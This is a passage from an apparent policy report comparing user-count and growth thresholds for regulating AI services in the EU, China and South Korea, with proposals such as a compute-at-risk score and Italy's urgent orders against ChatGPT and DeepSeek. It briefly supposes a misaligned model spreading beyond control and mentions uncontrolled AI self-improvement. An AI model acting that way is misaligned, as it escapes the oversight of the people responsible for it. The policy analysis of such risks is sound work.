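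The hosts may also offer slightly different versions of the model, and the authority would have to decide which to count together. It could borrow a rule from the Commission's guidelines, under which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

### Legal basis and speed

Röttger and colleagues do not examine whether the Act permits such reporting. One difficulty is that a company that only hosts someone else's model may not count as a provider, which the Act defines as an organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The developer does count as a provider, and may receive the extra duties because of use that it cannot see.

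Article 91 covers only individual requests, so it does not solve the problem. The Commission can also update Annex XIII through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full new legislative procedure. It could perhaps add a threshold for monthly users this way, but that would not by itself require anyone to report.

If the legal problems could be solved, monthly reports would reveal a jump in users much sooner than the DSA's six-month averages. When the invented search service jumped to 100 million users on 1 February, its first reported average above the threshold was for 30 September. A monthly report in March could have shown the jump.

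Monthly reports would still be too slow for a surge that lasts only days. Suppose reports arrive ten days after the end of each month. If millions of people start using a model on 2 March and stop on 6 March, the authority finds out on 10 April, five weeks after the surge ended. It also can't tell from a monthly count how short the surge was.

This delay matters little for the harm that concerns Röttger and colleagues, because small biases take time to change public opinion. It matters much more if users discover a security flaw or a dangerous ability in the first week. Weekly reports would work better then and should cost little more, since the study assumes that regular reporting is cheap once providers have set it up.

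## User thresholds in force in the EU, China and South Korea

Monthly user counts for individual models are still only a proposal. The EU, China and South Korea already have rules that impose duties based on user counts, but they count the users of a service, whichever models it runs on. All of these rules are level triggers, with levels from 100,000 to 45 million monthly users. The duties range from appointing a contact person to paying for yearly audits.

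### The EU's threshold of 45 million

The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is a tenth of the EU's population. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), services of that size create risks for society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller services. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5%, or about 22 million people, from its 2020 level. By October 2025, the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

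Once a provider's published six-month average reaches 45 million, the Commission checks that the service is an online platform or a search engine, and designates it. The heavier duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. If the Commission revokes the designation after a full year below the threshold, the duties end four months after it notifies the provider of the revocation.

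The Commission generally relies on providers' own numbers (Euronews, 2025), but it can reach its own conclusion. It marks two entries on its list of designated services, the pornography sites Pornhub and Stripchat, as its own findings. Stripchat is also the only service on the list to have lost its designation, which lasted from December 2023 to May 2025. The heavier duties started and ended four months after the respective decisions, so they applied for about 17 months.

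The Commission can decide quickly on familiar kinds of service. The first published averages were due on 17 February 2023, and it designated 19 services that April. Shein, an online shop, opened its marketplace for other sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024. The Commission designated it two months later. In its report, the Commission cites this case as evidence that the process is fast, but Shein already had 2.4 times the threshold when it reported the number.

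### ChatGPT's reported users

OpenAI has published five average user counts for ChatGPT's search function. The most recent, on OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million, about four times the threshold.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Growth factor | Doubling time | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | | | By January 2025 |
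| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 | 2.7 months | By 22 April 2025 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 | 3.9 months | By 22 October 2025 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3 | 15 months | 27 April 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2 | 27 months | By December 2026 |

*ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* (Gülen, 2025) confirms the two oldest figures and gives their reporting periods. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* traces the 11.2 million figure to a copy of OpenAI's page archived in January 2025.

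However, the two figures are not fully comparable. Both periods include October 2024, so their midpoints are only five months apart. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, the last day of the first period, so the 11.2 million must be almost entirely people who used earlier search features. Part of the near-fourfold rise therefore reflects the launch of a new product.

Sources differ slightly on when OpenAI published the third figure. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* gives 22 October 2025, but Travel Tomorrow reproduces a social media post from 21 October that already includes the figure.

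### Where the 22 months went

The designation on 31 August 2026 came eleven months after the end of September 2025, when OpenAI's average was already well above the threshold. Measuring from its last counting period gives only five months, which understates how long the response took.

ChatGPT search probably first exceeded 45 million users in a single month much earlier. If use grew steadily between the second and third averages, it rose by about 20% a month. On that assumption, monthly users first exceeded 45 million in February 2025, and the six-month average passed the threshold at the end of April, one month after the date of OpenAI's report. The next report was not due until the autumn.

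| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average catches up with monthly use | End of February 2025 (estimate) | End of April 2025 (estimate) | 2 months |
| OpenAI's next report | End of April 2025 | 21 or 22 October 2025 | Almost 6 months |
| The Commission classifies ChatGPT and decides | 21 or 22 October 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 10 months |
| OpenAI prepares to comply | 31 August 2026 | Turn of the year | 4 months |

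Measurement accounts for about eight of the 22 months. The Commission could have saved nearly six of them by asking OpenAI for a current figure at the end of April 2025, when the average would have been about 49 million.

Shein and the first 19 services each waited about two months under ordinary procedure, so the question of how to classify ChatGPT legally probably accounts for about eight of the ten months before the decision.

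Reports differ on when the four-month compliance period ends. PPC Land (2026) gives the end of December 2026, while the European Commission says "by January 2027". Under Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the period runs from the day the Commission notifies the provider. If the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August, the period ends at the end of 31 December, and the two reported dates are only hours apart. If it notified OpenAI later, the duties would start later in January. The Commission's list, as updated on 6 November, gave the date of the designation but not of the notification, and the decision was still unpublished.

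Penalties can take much longer. The Commission designated the online marketplace Temu on 31 May 2024 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026. A typical DSA investigation takes 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

OpenAI's figure of 120.4 million users is 2.7 times the DSA's threshold. But the DSA's heaviest duties apply only to online platforms and search engines, and it is not clear that a chatbot is either.

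The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject. Under the definition, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, the service returns results "in any format in which information related to the requested content can be ...". ChatGPT takes questions on any subject and can search the web, but it writes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog argues that "any format" covers written answers too, which seems right because the definition does not mention links.

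The requirement that a service be an "intermediary" is harder to meet. An intermediary service transmits or stores information that comes from other people, while a chatbot produces much of its text itself. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT would count as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise its results. That argument is weak, because almost any website with accounts stores something for its users. A stronger argument is that ChatGPT's search function passes on information from other people's websites, as a conventional search engine does.

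The European Commission settled on a similar view. In Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, an unnamed Commission source compares ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website on request. The source adds that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is built into X. In its press release on the designation, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

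The choice of category also affects liability. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI the legal protection that companies get when they host other people's content.

The Commission's review, which had begun by 22 October 2025, took longer than planned. In February 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she aimed to finish it by the end of March. On 10 April, a spokesman told Reuters that the Commission was still assessing the numbers and that large language models needed a "case-by-case" analysis (Williams and Meijer, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI published the figure of about 159 million on 27 April. The assessment was still continuing the next day (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital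 law*), and the decision came four months later.

Some of this work could have been done before ChatGPT crossed the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024. By April 2025, the published average had nearly quadrupled in five months and was 3.7 million users short of the threshold. If the same ten-month review had started then, it would have ended around the beginning of March 2026, six months sooner.

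The Commission should decide faster on the next chatbot with a search function, because it can reuse its reasoning for ChatGPT. If it moved as quickly as it did for Shein, the decision and the compliance period would together take about six months instead of fourteen. A new kind of AI service could still raise the same difficulty. In its 2025 report, the Commission concluded that the DSA's categories were adequate, but said that advances in generative AI might require it to review them again in the evaluation due by 17 November 2027.

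### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web, because Article 3 of the DSA defines an active user of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and been shown indexed information. OpenAI does not publish the total number of ChatGPT users in the EU, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the figure leaves out.

The figure can also rise without any new users, because ChatGPT often searches the web without the user requesting it. If a chatbot has 200 million monthly users in the EU and 40% of them receive at least one answer based on a search, its reported figure is 80 million. If an update makes the chatbot search more often and the share rises to 60%, the figure becomes 120 million. This may explain some of the growth in OpenAI's series, but the published averages don't show how much.

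The figure also leaves out people who use an OpenAI model through other companies' products. Those companies may not have to publish user numbers either, because they do not necessarily run an online platform or search engine.

Companies also report each service separately. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* gives about 22.2 million monthly users for its search engine in the period to June 2026 and 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai. The chatbot's margin of error is 618,000, as large as the figure itself, but this hardly matters so far below the threshold. For a service with about 45 million users, even the search engine's margin of 1.6 million could make it unclear whether the service had crossed the threshold.

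Counting the users of a single function is normal practice under the DSA. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature, a small part of what people do with the app, had 51.7 million users.

OpenAI's duties may cover more of ChatGPT than the user count does. The Next Web says the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it could reach further, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one of these. They also note that a partial designation would not be unusual, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. The Commission says it can now investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and any related system, but how far the duties extend will depend on how it supervises the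 company.

A model that is part of a service the Commission has already designated does not need its own user count. X, for example, has had the heavier duties since 2023, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that included Grok. Providers of designated services must also assess risks before launching any function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If a designated social network with 100 million EU users added a chatbot overnight, this duty would apply before the jump in use. An independent chatbot that gained as many users overnight would have the duty only after going through all the stages in the table.

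### China's thresholds for human-like AI services

China's user thresholds are far lower, but apply to a much narrower group of services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). In the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures define these services as ones that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction.

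The rules typically cover AI companions, virtual partners and AI counselling, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). They exclude customer service bots, question-and-answer tools and work assistants unless these provide continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot could therefore have 100 million users in China without meeting either threshold, though it would still be subject to China's broader rules on generative AI.

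Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the occasions on which a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial cyberspace authority:

- before it launches such a service or adds human-like features to an existing one
- when new technology significantly changes the service
- when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
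- when security risks could affect national security or the public interest
- in other circumstances that the Cyberspace Administration specifies

The user threshold therefore triggers a second assessment of a service that its provider has already assessed. The assessment must cover the number of users, how long they use the service, their ages, and how the provider handles emergencies such as a user who threatens suicide. The provider has to guess at most of this before launch, but has data once the service reaches 100,000 active users.

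Reaching either threshold triggers an assessment. A service reaches the monthly threshold first if more than one in ten of its registered users is active each month. For example, a service with 300,000 registered users and 100,000 active ones must carry out an assessment, even though it has less than a third of the registrations needed to reach the other threshold. The registration threshold covers services with many dormant accounts. An app that attracted a million registered users during a brief fad would have to assess its safety even if only 20,000 remained and the assessment would protect few people.

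Neither Han Kun nor Latham & Watkins mentions an averaging period or a deadline for the new report. Without averaging, one month with 100,000 active users is enough to trigger the report. A companion app that starts with 10,000 monthly users and doubles every month would reach 100,000 in just over three months and 45 million in about a year.

The provider's duty also begins without a decision like a DSA designation. However, the provincial authorities review the reports only once a year, and on paper. If a provider skips an assessment, the authorities can order one and inspect the provider's premises. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filings before listing it, and must act against services that break the rules, such as by removing them. These app store controls are probably a stronger incentive to comply than the fines, which reach at most 200,000 yuan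 (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm.

CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) shows that China's draft rules of 27 December 2025 already contained both user thresholds. The final rules took effect less than seven months later.

### South Korea's threshold for a local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a local representative. News reports and law-firm summaries usually give the user threshold as an average of 1 million daily users in South Korea over three months. Exceeding a separate revenue threshold is reportedly also enough, so the requirement can apply to a company with a popular free service or to one with few users but high revenue from a business product.

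Because the threshold is based on daily users, a service can cross it without gaining new users. If 3 million South Koreans go from using a foreign chatbot on six days of a 30-day month to using it on 12, the average number of daily users rises from 600,000 to 1.2 million.

The delay depends on which three months the authorities average. If daily use jumps from 400,000 to 1.6 million on 1 January, a rolling three-month average reaches 1 million in mid-February. If the authorities look only at the last three months of each calendar year, the same jump has no effect until the end of December.

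### Why the levels differ so widely

| Rule | Metric | Averaging period | Level | Consequence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, DSA | Monthly users in the EU | Six months | 45 million | Designation, then risk assessments, audits and access to data for researchers | About 22 months for ChatGPT, from monthly use above 45 million to the duties |
| China, human-like services | Monthly active users | None mentioned | 100,000 | New safety assessment and report | No official decision needed; yearly review |
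| China, human-like services | Registered users | None mentioned | 1 million | New safety assessment and report | No official decision needed; yearly review |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Daily users in South Korea | Three months, as reported | 1 million | Local representative | Up to three months with a rolling average, a year or more with a year-end count |

The gap is wider relative to population. The EU threshold is one in ten residents, while 100,000 people are about one in 14,000 residents of China. South Korea's threshold is about one in 50 residents on an average day. For the example chatbot used on 12 days a month, that equals 2.5 million monthly users, or roughly one in 20 residents.

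The thresholds differ largely because the rules are meant to prevent different harms. The DSA's heaviest duties concern effects on elections, public debate and public health across a continent, and a service with few users is unlikely to cause these. The Chinese rules concern emotional dependence and self-harm. A companion app can harm even a single user in these ways, so regulators have no reason to wait until a tenth of the population has signed up. South Korea's rule mainly ensures that the government has someone in the country to contact, which is useful even when a service is far too small to influence an election.

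The cost of the duties also limits how low a threshold can be set. Estimates of the cost of DSA compliance for a large platform range from $150 million, by the CCIA Research Center, to €260 million a year, by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, according to Verfassungsblog. The higher estimate is about €5.80 per user for a platform with 45 million users. For a service with 100,000 users, the same total would be €2,600 per user, and almost no service of that size could survive. A smaller service would probably pay less, but some costs, such as an outside audit, do not shrink in proportion to the number of users. A safety report or a local representative costs far less, so lawmakers can require it from much smaller companies.

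A low threshold also creates more work for the authority. The Commission supervises the heavier duties itself and had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026. At a threshold of 100,000 users, it would have to examine far more services one by one. China avoids this problem because providers assess themselves and provincial offices share the review of their reports. The EU could do something similar by adding a lower threshold, perhaps at 5 million monthly users, at which the provider of a new kind of service would have to explain which legal category it belongs to. At the growth rates in OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT search would have crossed that level by October 2024, about a year before the Commission is known to have begun its assessment.

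## Proposals that react to speed of change

None of the user thresholds in the EU, China and South Korea depends on how fast a service grows. A trigger based on growth rate would also need a minimum service size, so that tiny services don't set it off.

### Combining size and growth

Suppose in one month a small service grows from 10,000 users to 100,000 and a large one from 100 million to 130 million. A rule triggered when use doubles within a month would catch the small service but miss the large one, which gained over 300 times as many people. Lowering the threshold to 25% growth would catch both, but also many more tiny services.

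A rule could instead count added users, but with a threshold of 1 million a month, a service with 500 million users would trigger it by growing 0.2% in a month.

The combined rule in the table requires at least 1 million users at the end of the month and growth of at least 25% during that month. Both figures are illustrative.

| Service | Users at start and end of month | Growth | Doubling rule | Combined rule |
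|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small service, first month | 10,000 to 100,000 | 900% | Yes | No |
| Small service, second month | 100,000 to 1 million | 900% | Yes | Yes |
| Large service | 100 to 130 million | 30% | No | Yes |
| Mature service | 500 to 510 million | 2% | No | No |

The combined rule is triggered by the small service a month later than the doubling rule is, when the service has enough users to matter. It is not triggered by the mature service's 10 million new users, which makes sense only if a level trigger already covers services of that size.

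For new models, which have no earlier count to compare with, the rule can express growth as a share of current users:

added share = (users now − users a month ago) / users now

Growth of 25% corresponds to an added share of 20%. A model that goes from zero to 5 million users in its first month has an added share of 100%, so it triggers the rule.

The 25% threshold is high enough that the 14% rise caused by returning students in the earlier example would not trigger the rule. OpenAI's first two published averages for ChatGPT search imply growth of about 30% a month in the second half of 2024, partly because the company launched a new product. With monthly counts, ChatGPT search would probably have triggered the rule by the end of that year, about four months before its six-month average passed 45 million. If the rule had started only in spring 2025, ChatGPT search might never have triggered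 it, because growth had slowed to about 20% a month.

### A risk score that rises with reach

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts a more elaborate design from banking. The Basel III rules, which international supervisors agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. As a model's risk score rises, Mehta would require its developer to do more safety testing, undergo more independent audits and accept tighter limits on the model.

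The proposal covers only models that developers use internally, for their own research, testing and production. Developers often use their most capable models this way before releasing them, and few rules apply at that stage. Mehta leaves public releases for a later phase, so a surge in the public's use of a chatbot would not trigger a response yet. The same formula could also apply to public models.

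The score is called effective compute-at-risk:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach both run from 0 to 1. An autonomy of 1 means the model acts as independently as the most autonomous system so far. Reach is the share of users and connected systems that the model could affect if it went wrong, relative to the most widely deployed model. The EU studies discussed earlier count only people, not connected systems.

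Take a model that needed 5 × 10^26 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.8. If its reach rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its score rises fivefold:

- before: 5 × 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^25
- after: 5 × 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 × 10^26

In Mehta's illustration, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so the model enters it once its reach passes 0.125, even though its training and abilities haven't changed. The authority recalculates the score whenever reach changes, so it doesn't have to wait for a six-month average.

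Reach can also rise without any new users. In Mehta's worked example, about 400 researchers use a model inside a company, but the model can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. Mehta therefore gives it a reach of 0.15 (possible range 0.10 to 0.25). Its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). At 3 × 10^26 operations, the central estimates give a score of about 3.2 × 10^25, below the strictest tier. But the authority uses the upper end of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in that tier. A company that discloses more can narrow the ranges and may lower the model's score.

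The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of sudden uptake. First, autonomy and reach can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed training compute. The strictest tier therefore requires a minimum amount of training compute, and a model trained with 10^25 operations would stay out of it even if it became the most widely used in the world.

Second, reach is measured relative to the leading model. Suppose it depends only on users, and the leading model has 1 billion while another has 100 million. Their reach scores are 1 and 0.1. If both models double their users in a month, the user counts rise by a total of 1.1 billion, but neither score changes. Mehta wants the scale to change with the sector, but an authority worried about sudden uptake would do better to divide by a fixed number, such as the country's population.

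Two other measures affect the requirements. The first is the number of hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access to the model. In the example, weighting reduces 1,680 hours to 588, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000, mainly because the company's own staff did most of the testing. The second is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model in the example scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

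The company must then restrict the model's network connections, suspend its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools until the authority has reassessed it. The freeze on new users would directly slow uptake, but a service under the DSA's heaviest duties can keep growing while it complies.

### An index for the whole sector

Mehta also proposes a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the combined score of the most important laboratories has changed over the previous weeks to few quarters. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models have crossed thresholds in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how quickly results on standard agent tasks are improving.

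Suppose the laboratories' scores add up to 4 × 10^26 at the start of a quarter, including the model whose reach was 0.1. When its reach rises to 0.5, the total becomes 5.6 × 10^26, an increase of 40%. The total would also have risen by 40% if every model's reach had stayed the same but every laboratory had replaced its models with ones that took 40% more compute to train. An authority would have to look at reach and training compute separately to see which had caused the rise.

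If the index rises, the authority decides whether to tighten the rules and must publicly explain what it will do and why. Mehta calls this "guided discretion" and concedes that the authority can't use the index to distinguish a real acceleration from competitive racing or the spread of ideas. Because false alarms are likely, requiring an explanation is safer than restricting automatically. However, the proposal sets no level at which the authority must respond, so a reluctant authority could argue that the index hasn't risen enough.

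A dangerous test result could tighten controls at once, regardless of the trailing period. Requirements would relax when progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

The system would begin as a voluntary American pilot. The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, would evaluate them. Neither body currently has the power to demand such reports.

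### The banking rule behind the index

Mehta modelled the index on the credit-to-GDP gap, which bank supervisors use to judge whether lending has grown dangerously fast:

gap = credit to households and firms as a percentage of GDP − long-run trend of that percentage

The rule combines level and speed differently from the minimum-size rule. A country whose credit has stood at 200% of GDP for decades has a gap near zero, because its trend is also about 200%. A gap opens only when credit grows faster than its trend.

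The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published guidance in 2010 that links the gap to extra capital. Banks need none if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets if it is 10 or more. Between those levels, the requirement rises in a straight line:

extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the extra capital required is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion. Supervisors normally give banks up to a year to raise the capital, but can lower the requirement immediately.

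The gap has a fairly good record as an early warning. In 2011, Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements compared it with other indicators and found it the best at signalling the build-up before banking crises. It was less useful for deciding when to release the capital, because credit falls slowly once a crisis begins.

Critics question whether the credit-to-GDP gap works in real time. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend is hard to estimate at the end of a series, where supervisors need it. An authority that compares a model's use with its recent trend would have the same problem.

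Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected in the same year that the gap often rises when the economy shrinks. If credit is 150% of GDP and GDP falls by 4%, the ratio rises to about 156% without any new lending. Until the trend adjusts, a gap that was zero rises to 6.25 points, and the formula requires 1.3% more capital during a recession.

Supervisors therefore treat the formula as a guide. From July 2023, the Bank of England required 2% extra capital on British lending, although the gap was well below zero, a level at which the formula requires none. Guided discretion let supervisors override a poor signal, but banks could not have predicted the requirement from the formula.

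### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Supervisors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but Mehta points out that AI laboratories have no equivalent accounts for capability. Compute can be partly measured, while autonomy and reach have to be estimated. Investors also constantly reassess a bank's risk through its share price and borrowing costs, and AI laboratories face no comparable check on their models' safety.

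Speed is a larger problem. Credit booms last for years, so a year's notice is tolerable, but if a model's use doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in that time. Supervisors could also test the credit gap against decades of data and many banking crises, while an authority choosing an AI threshold has only a few years of data and no comparable list of disasters.

If a bank fails despite its extra capital, the central bank can lend to the rest of the system. Mehta sees no equivalent for a misaligned model that has spread, so the extra testing has to work beforehand, but its level depends on uncertain scores. Mehta acknowledges that precise-looking ratios and tiers could create false assurance, and wants to use exercises to find out whether the measures work before anyone relies on them.

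### Firms that will soon be entrenched

EU competition policy already has a legal basis for acting on expected growth. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes rules on gatekeepers, large companies that control how businesses reach customers online. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company's position counts as entrenched and durable if the service has met both thresholds in each of the last three financial years. The Act also sets a test for the company's turnover or market value.

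The three-year condition delays the response to sudden growth. A service that passes the thresholds in its first year must stay above them for two more years before the company has to notify the Commission. The company then has two months to notify, the Commission has up to 45 working days to decide, and the company has six months to comply. The whole process can take almost four years from the start of the first year.

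The Act has a faster route for a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but "will foreseeably enjoy such a position in the near future". The Commission can designate it after a market investigation, even if it has not met the thresholds. The Act's recitals list "high relative growth rates" among the signs that a company will become entrenched. They argue for acting before one company gains a lead its rivals can no longer close.

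The Commission may then apply only the duties needed to prevent the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. For example, it can require the company to let businesses offer lower prices elsewhere or contact their own customers free of charge. Lighter duties make sense because a growth forecast can be wrong. If the company stops growing, the Commission has fewer obligations to remove when it reviews the designation.

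The route is still slow. The Commission aims to finish the investigation within 12 months, and the company then has six months to comply. In those 18 months, a service that doubled its users every three months would grow from 1 million users to 64 million. The Act also sets no growth rate at which the Commission must open an investigation, so this provision allows early action but is not a true trigger.

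The Commission relied partly on a forecast when it designated iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, on 29 April 2024. According to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025), the number of end users was below the threshold, but the Commission found that it was close and expected it to rise soon. The Commission also concluded that Apple's position was already entrenched. Designating an established product with slightly too few users is much easier to justify than designating a newcomer on the basis of its fast growth.

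Whether a fast-growing chatbot could be designated next depends on its legal category. The Act covers virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a hotel through another company's app seems closer to that definition than one that only answers questions. In its *DMA Review*, the European Commission says it will assess whether certain AI services count as virtual assistants but will not change the designation criteria. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that generative AI will not become its own category for now.

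The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services as of April, none of them a stand-alone chatbot. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, calls the review a missed opportunity to deal with AI and cloud services. The Commission's caution is understandable after only two years of enforcement, but it could start deciding now which service category chatbots fall under, since the DSA case showed that this can take longer than counting users.

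If the Commission accepted ChatGPT search as a core service under the Digital Markets Act and counted roughly the same users as under the DSA, the first full year above 45 million users would probably be 2025. The service could not meet the three-year condition before the end of 2027, so the Commission could designate it sooner only through the forward-looking route.

### Support that grows with disruption

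In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a trigger based on AI's effect on jobs rather than how many people use it. The company's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". According to The Decoder, the support would start automatically and end when conditions stabilised. The Next Web (2026) reports that the triggers would be measures of how many workers AI has displaced.

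OpenAI's summary doesn't say how to calculate displacement or what the thresholds should be. The calculation is hard because people also lose jobs for other reasons. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 7% in occupations that AI can largely do, and from 4% to 5% in the others. One could attribute the extra 2 percentage points to AI, but a recession that hit office work harder than other work would produce the same figures.

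If support expanded only when AI-related unemployment rose by 1 point within a year, a steady rise of half a point a year would never trigger it. After ten years, 5% of these workers would be out of work and not receiving the extra support. For help that people need as long as they are out of work, a trigger based on the level of unemployment is safer, perhaps with a second trigger that starts payments earlier when unemployment rises quickly.

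*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who mostly objected to the lack of detail in OpenAI's wider set of ideas. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, said the ideas were not wrong but lacked real mechanisms. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the document cover for "regulatory nihilism". Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought it deserved serious attention, but noted that no one has a greater interest in the outcome than OpenAI. That interest matters if OpenAI also supplies the data for the trigger, because it could influence usage figures from its own servers more easily than employment figures from a statistical office.

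OpenAI described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and has since funded outside work on some of them. In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects. A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link signs of low, moderate and high disruption to prepared policies. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which pays out when a whole occupation changes, so workers may not have to prove that they lost their own jobs because of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology will develop criteria for when signs of uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems should lead to a coordinated response. The projects will run for six months, with results due in 2027.

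## What has set off fast responses so far

Authorities have restricted popular AI services within days, far faster than any of the user thresholds would have allowed. They used laws on data protection, online safety and export control, none of which required them to count users first.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did not restrict ChatGPT during that rise. On 20 March 2023, users' conversations and subscribers' payment details leaked, according to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there.

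The order, translated in *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), mentions "numerous media reports" about ChatGPT but not the leak or the number of users. It relies on four breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about them, and did not check whether users were at least 13. Liguori and Foco say in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023) that both the media coverage and the leak led to the inquiry.

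The four faults had probably existed since the launch, when ChatGPT had few users. Its popularity and the leak help explain why the Garante acted in March, but the legal case would have been much the same the previous December.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting. The full board had to ratify the order within 30 days or it would lapse, and did so on 8 April. Three days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* required OpenAI to take nine measures, seven of them by 30 April. The nine included an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data. The restriction lasted 29 days. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI had met several conditions, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports.

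The full investigation took much longer. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome suspended that decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled it on 18 March 2026, three years after the urgent order, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). It based the annulment on a single point about jurisdiction, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

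### DeepSeek in four countries

DeepSeek announced its new model on 20 January 2025, according to QuotidianoPiù (2025), and its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within days. On 28 January, the Garante asked the company what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The Garante's press release *IA* (2025) cites a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy as the reason for the request.

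DeepSeek had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. It said it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January, ten days after the model's announcement, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

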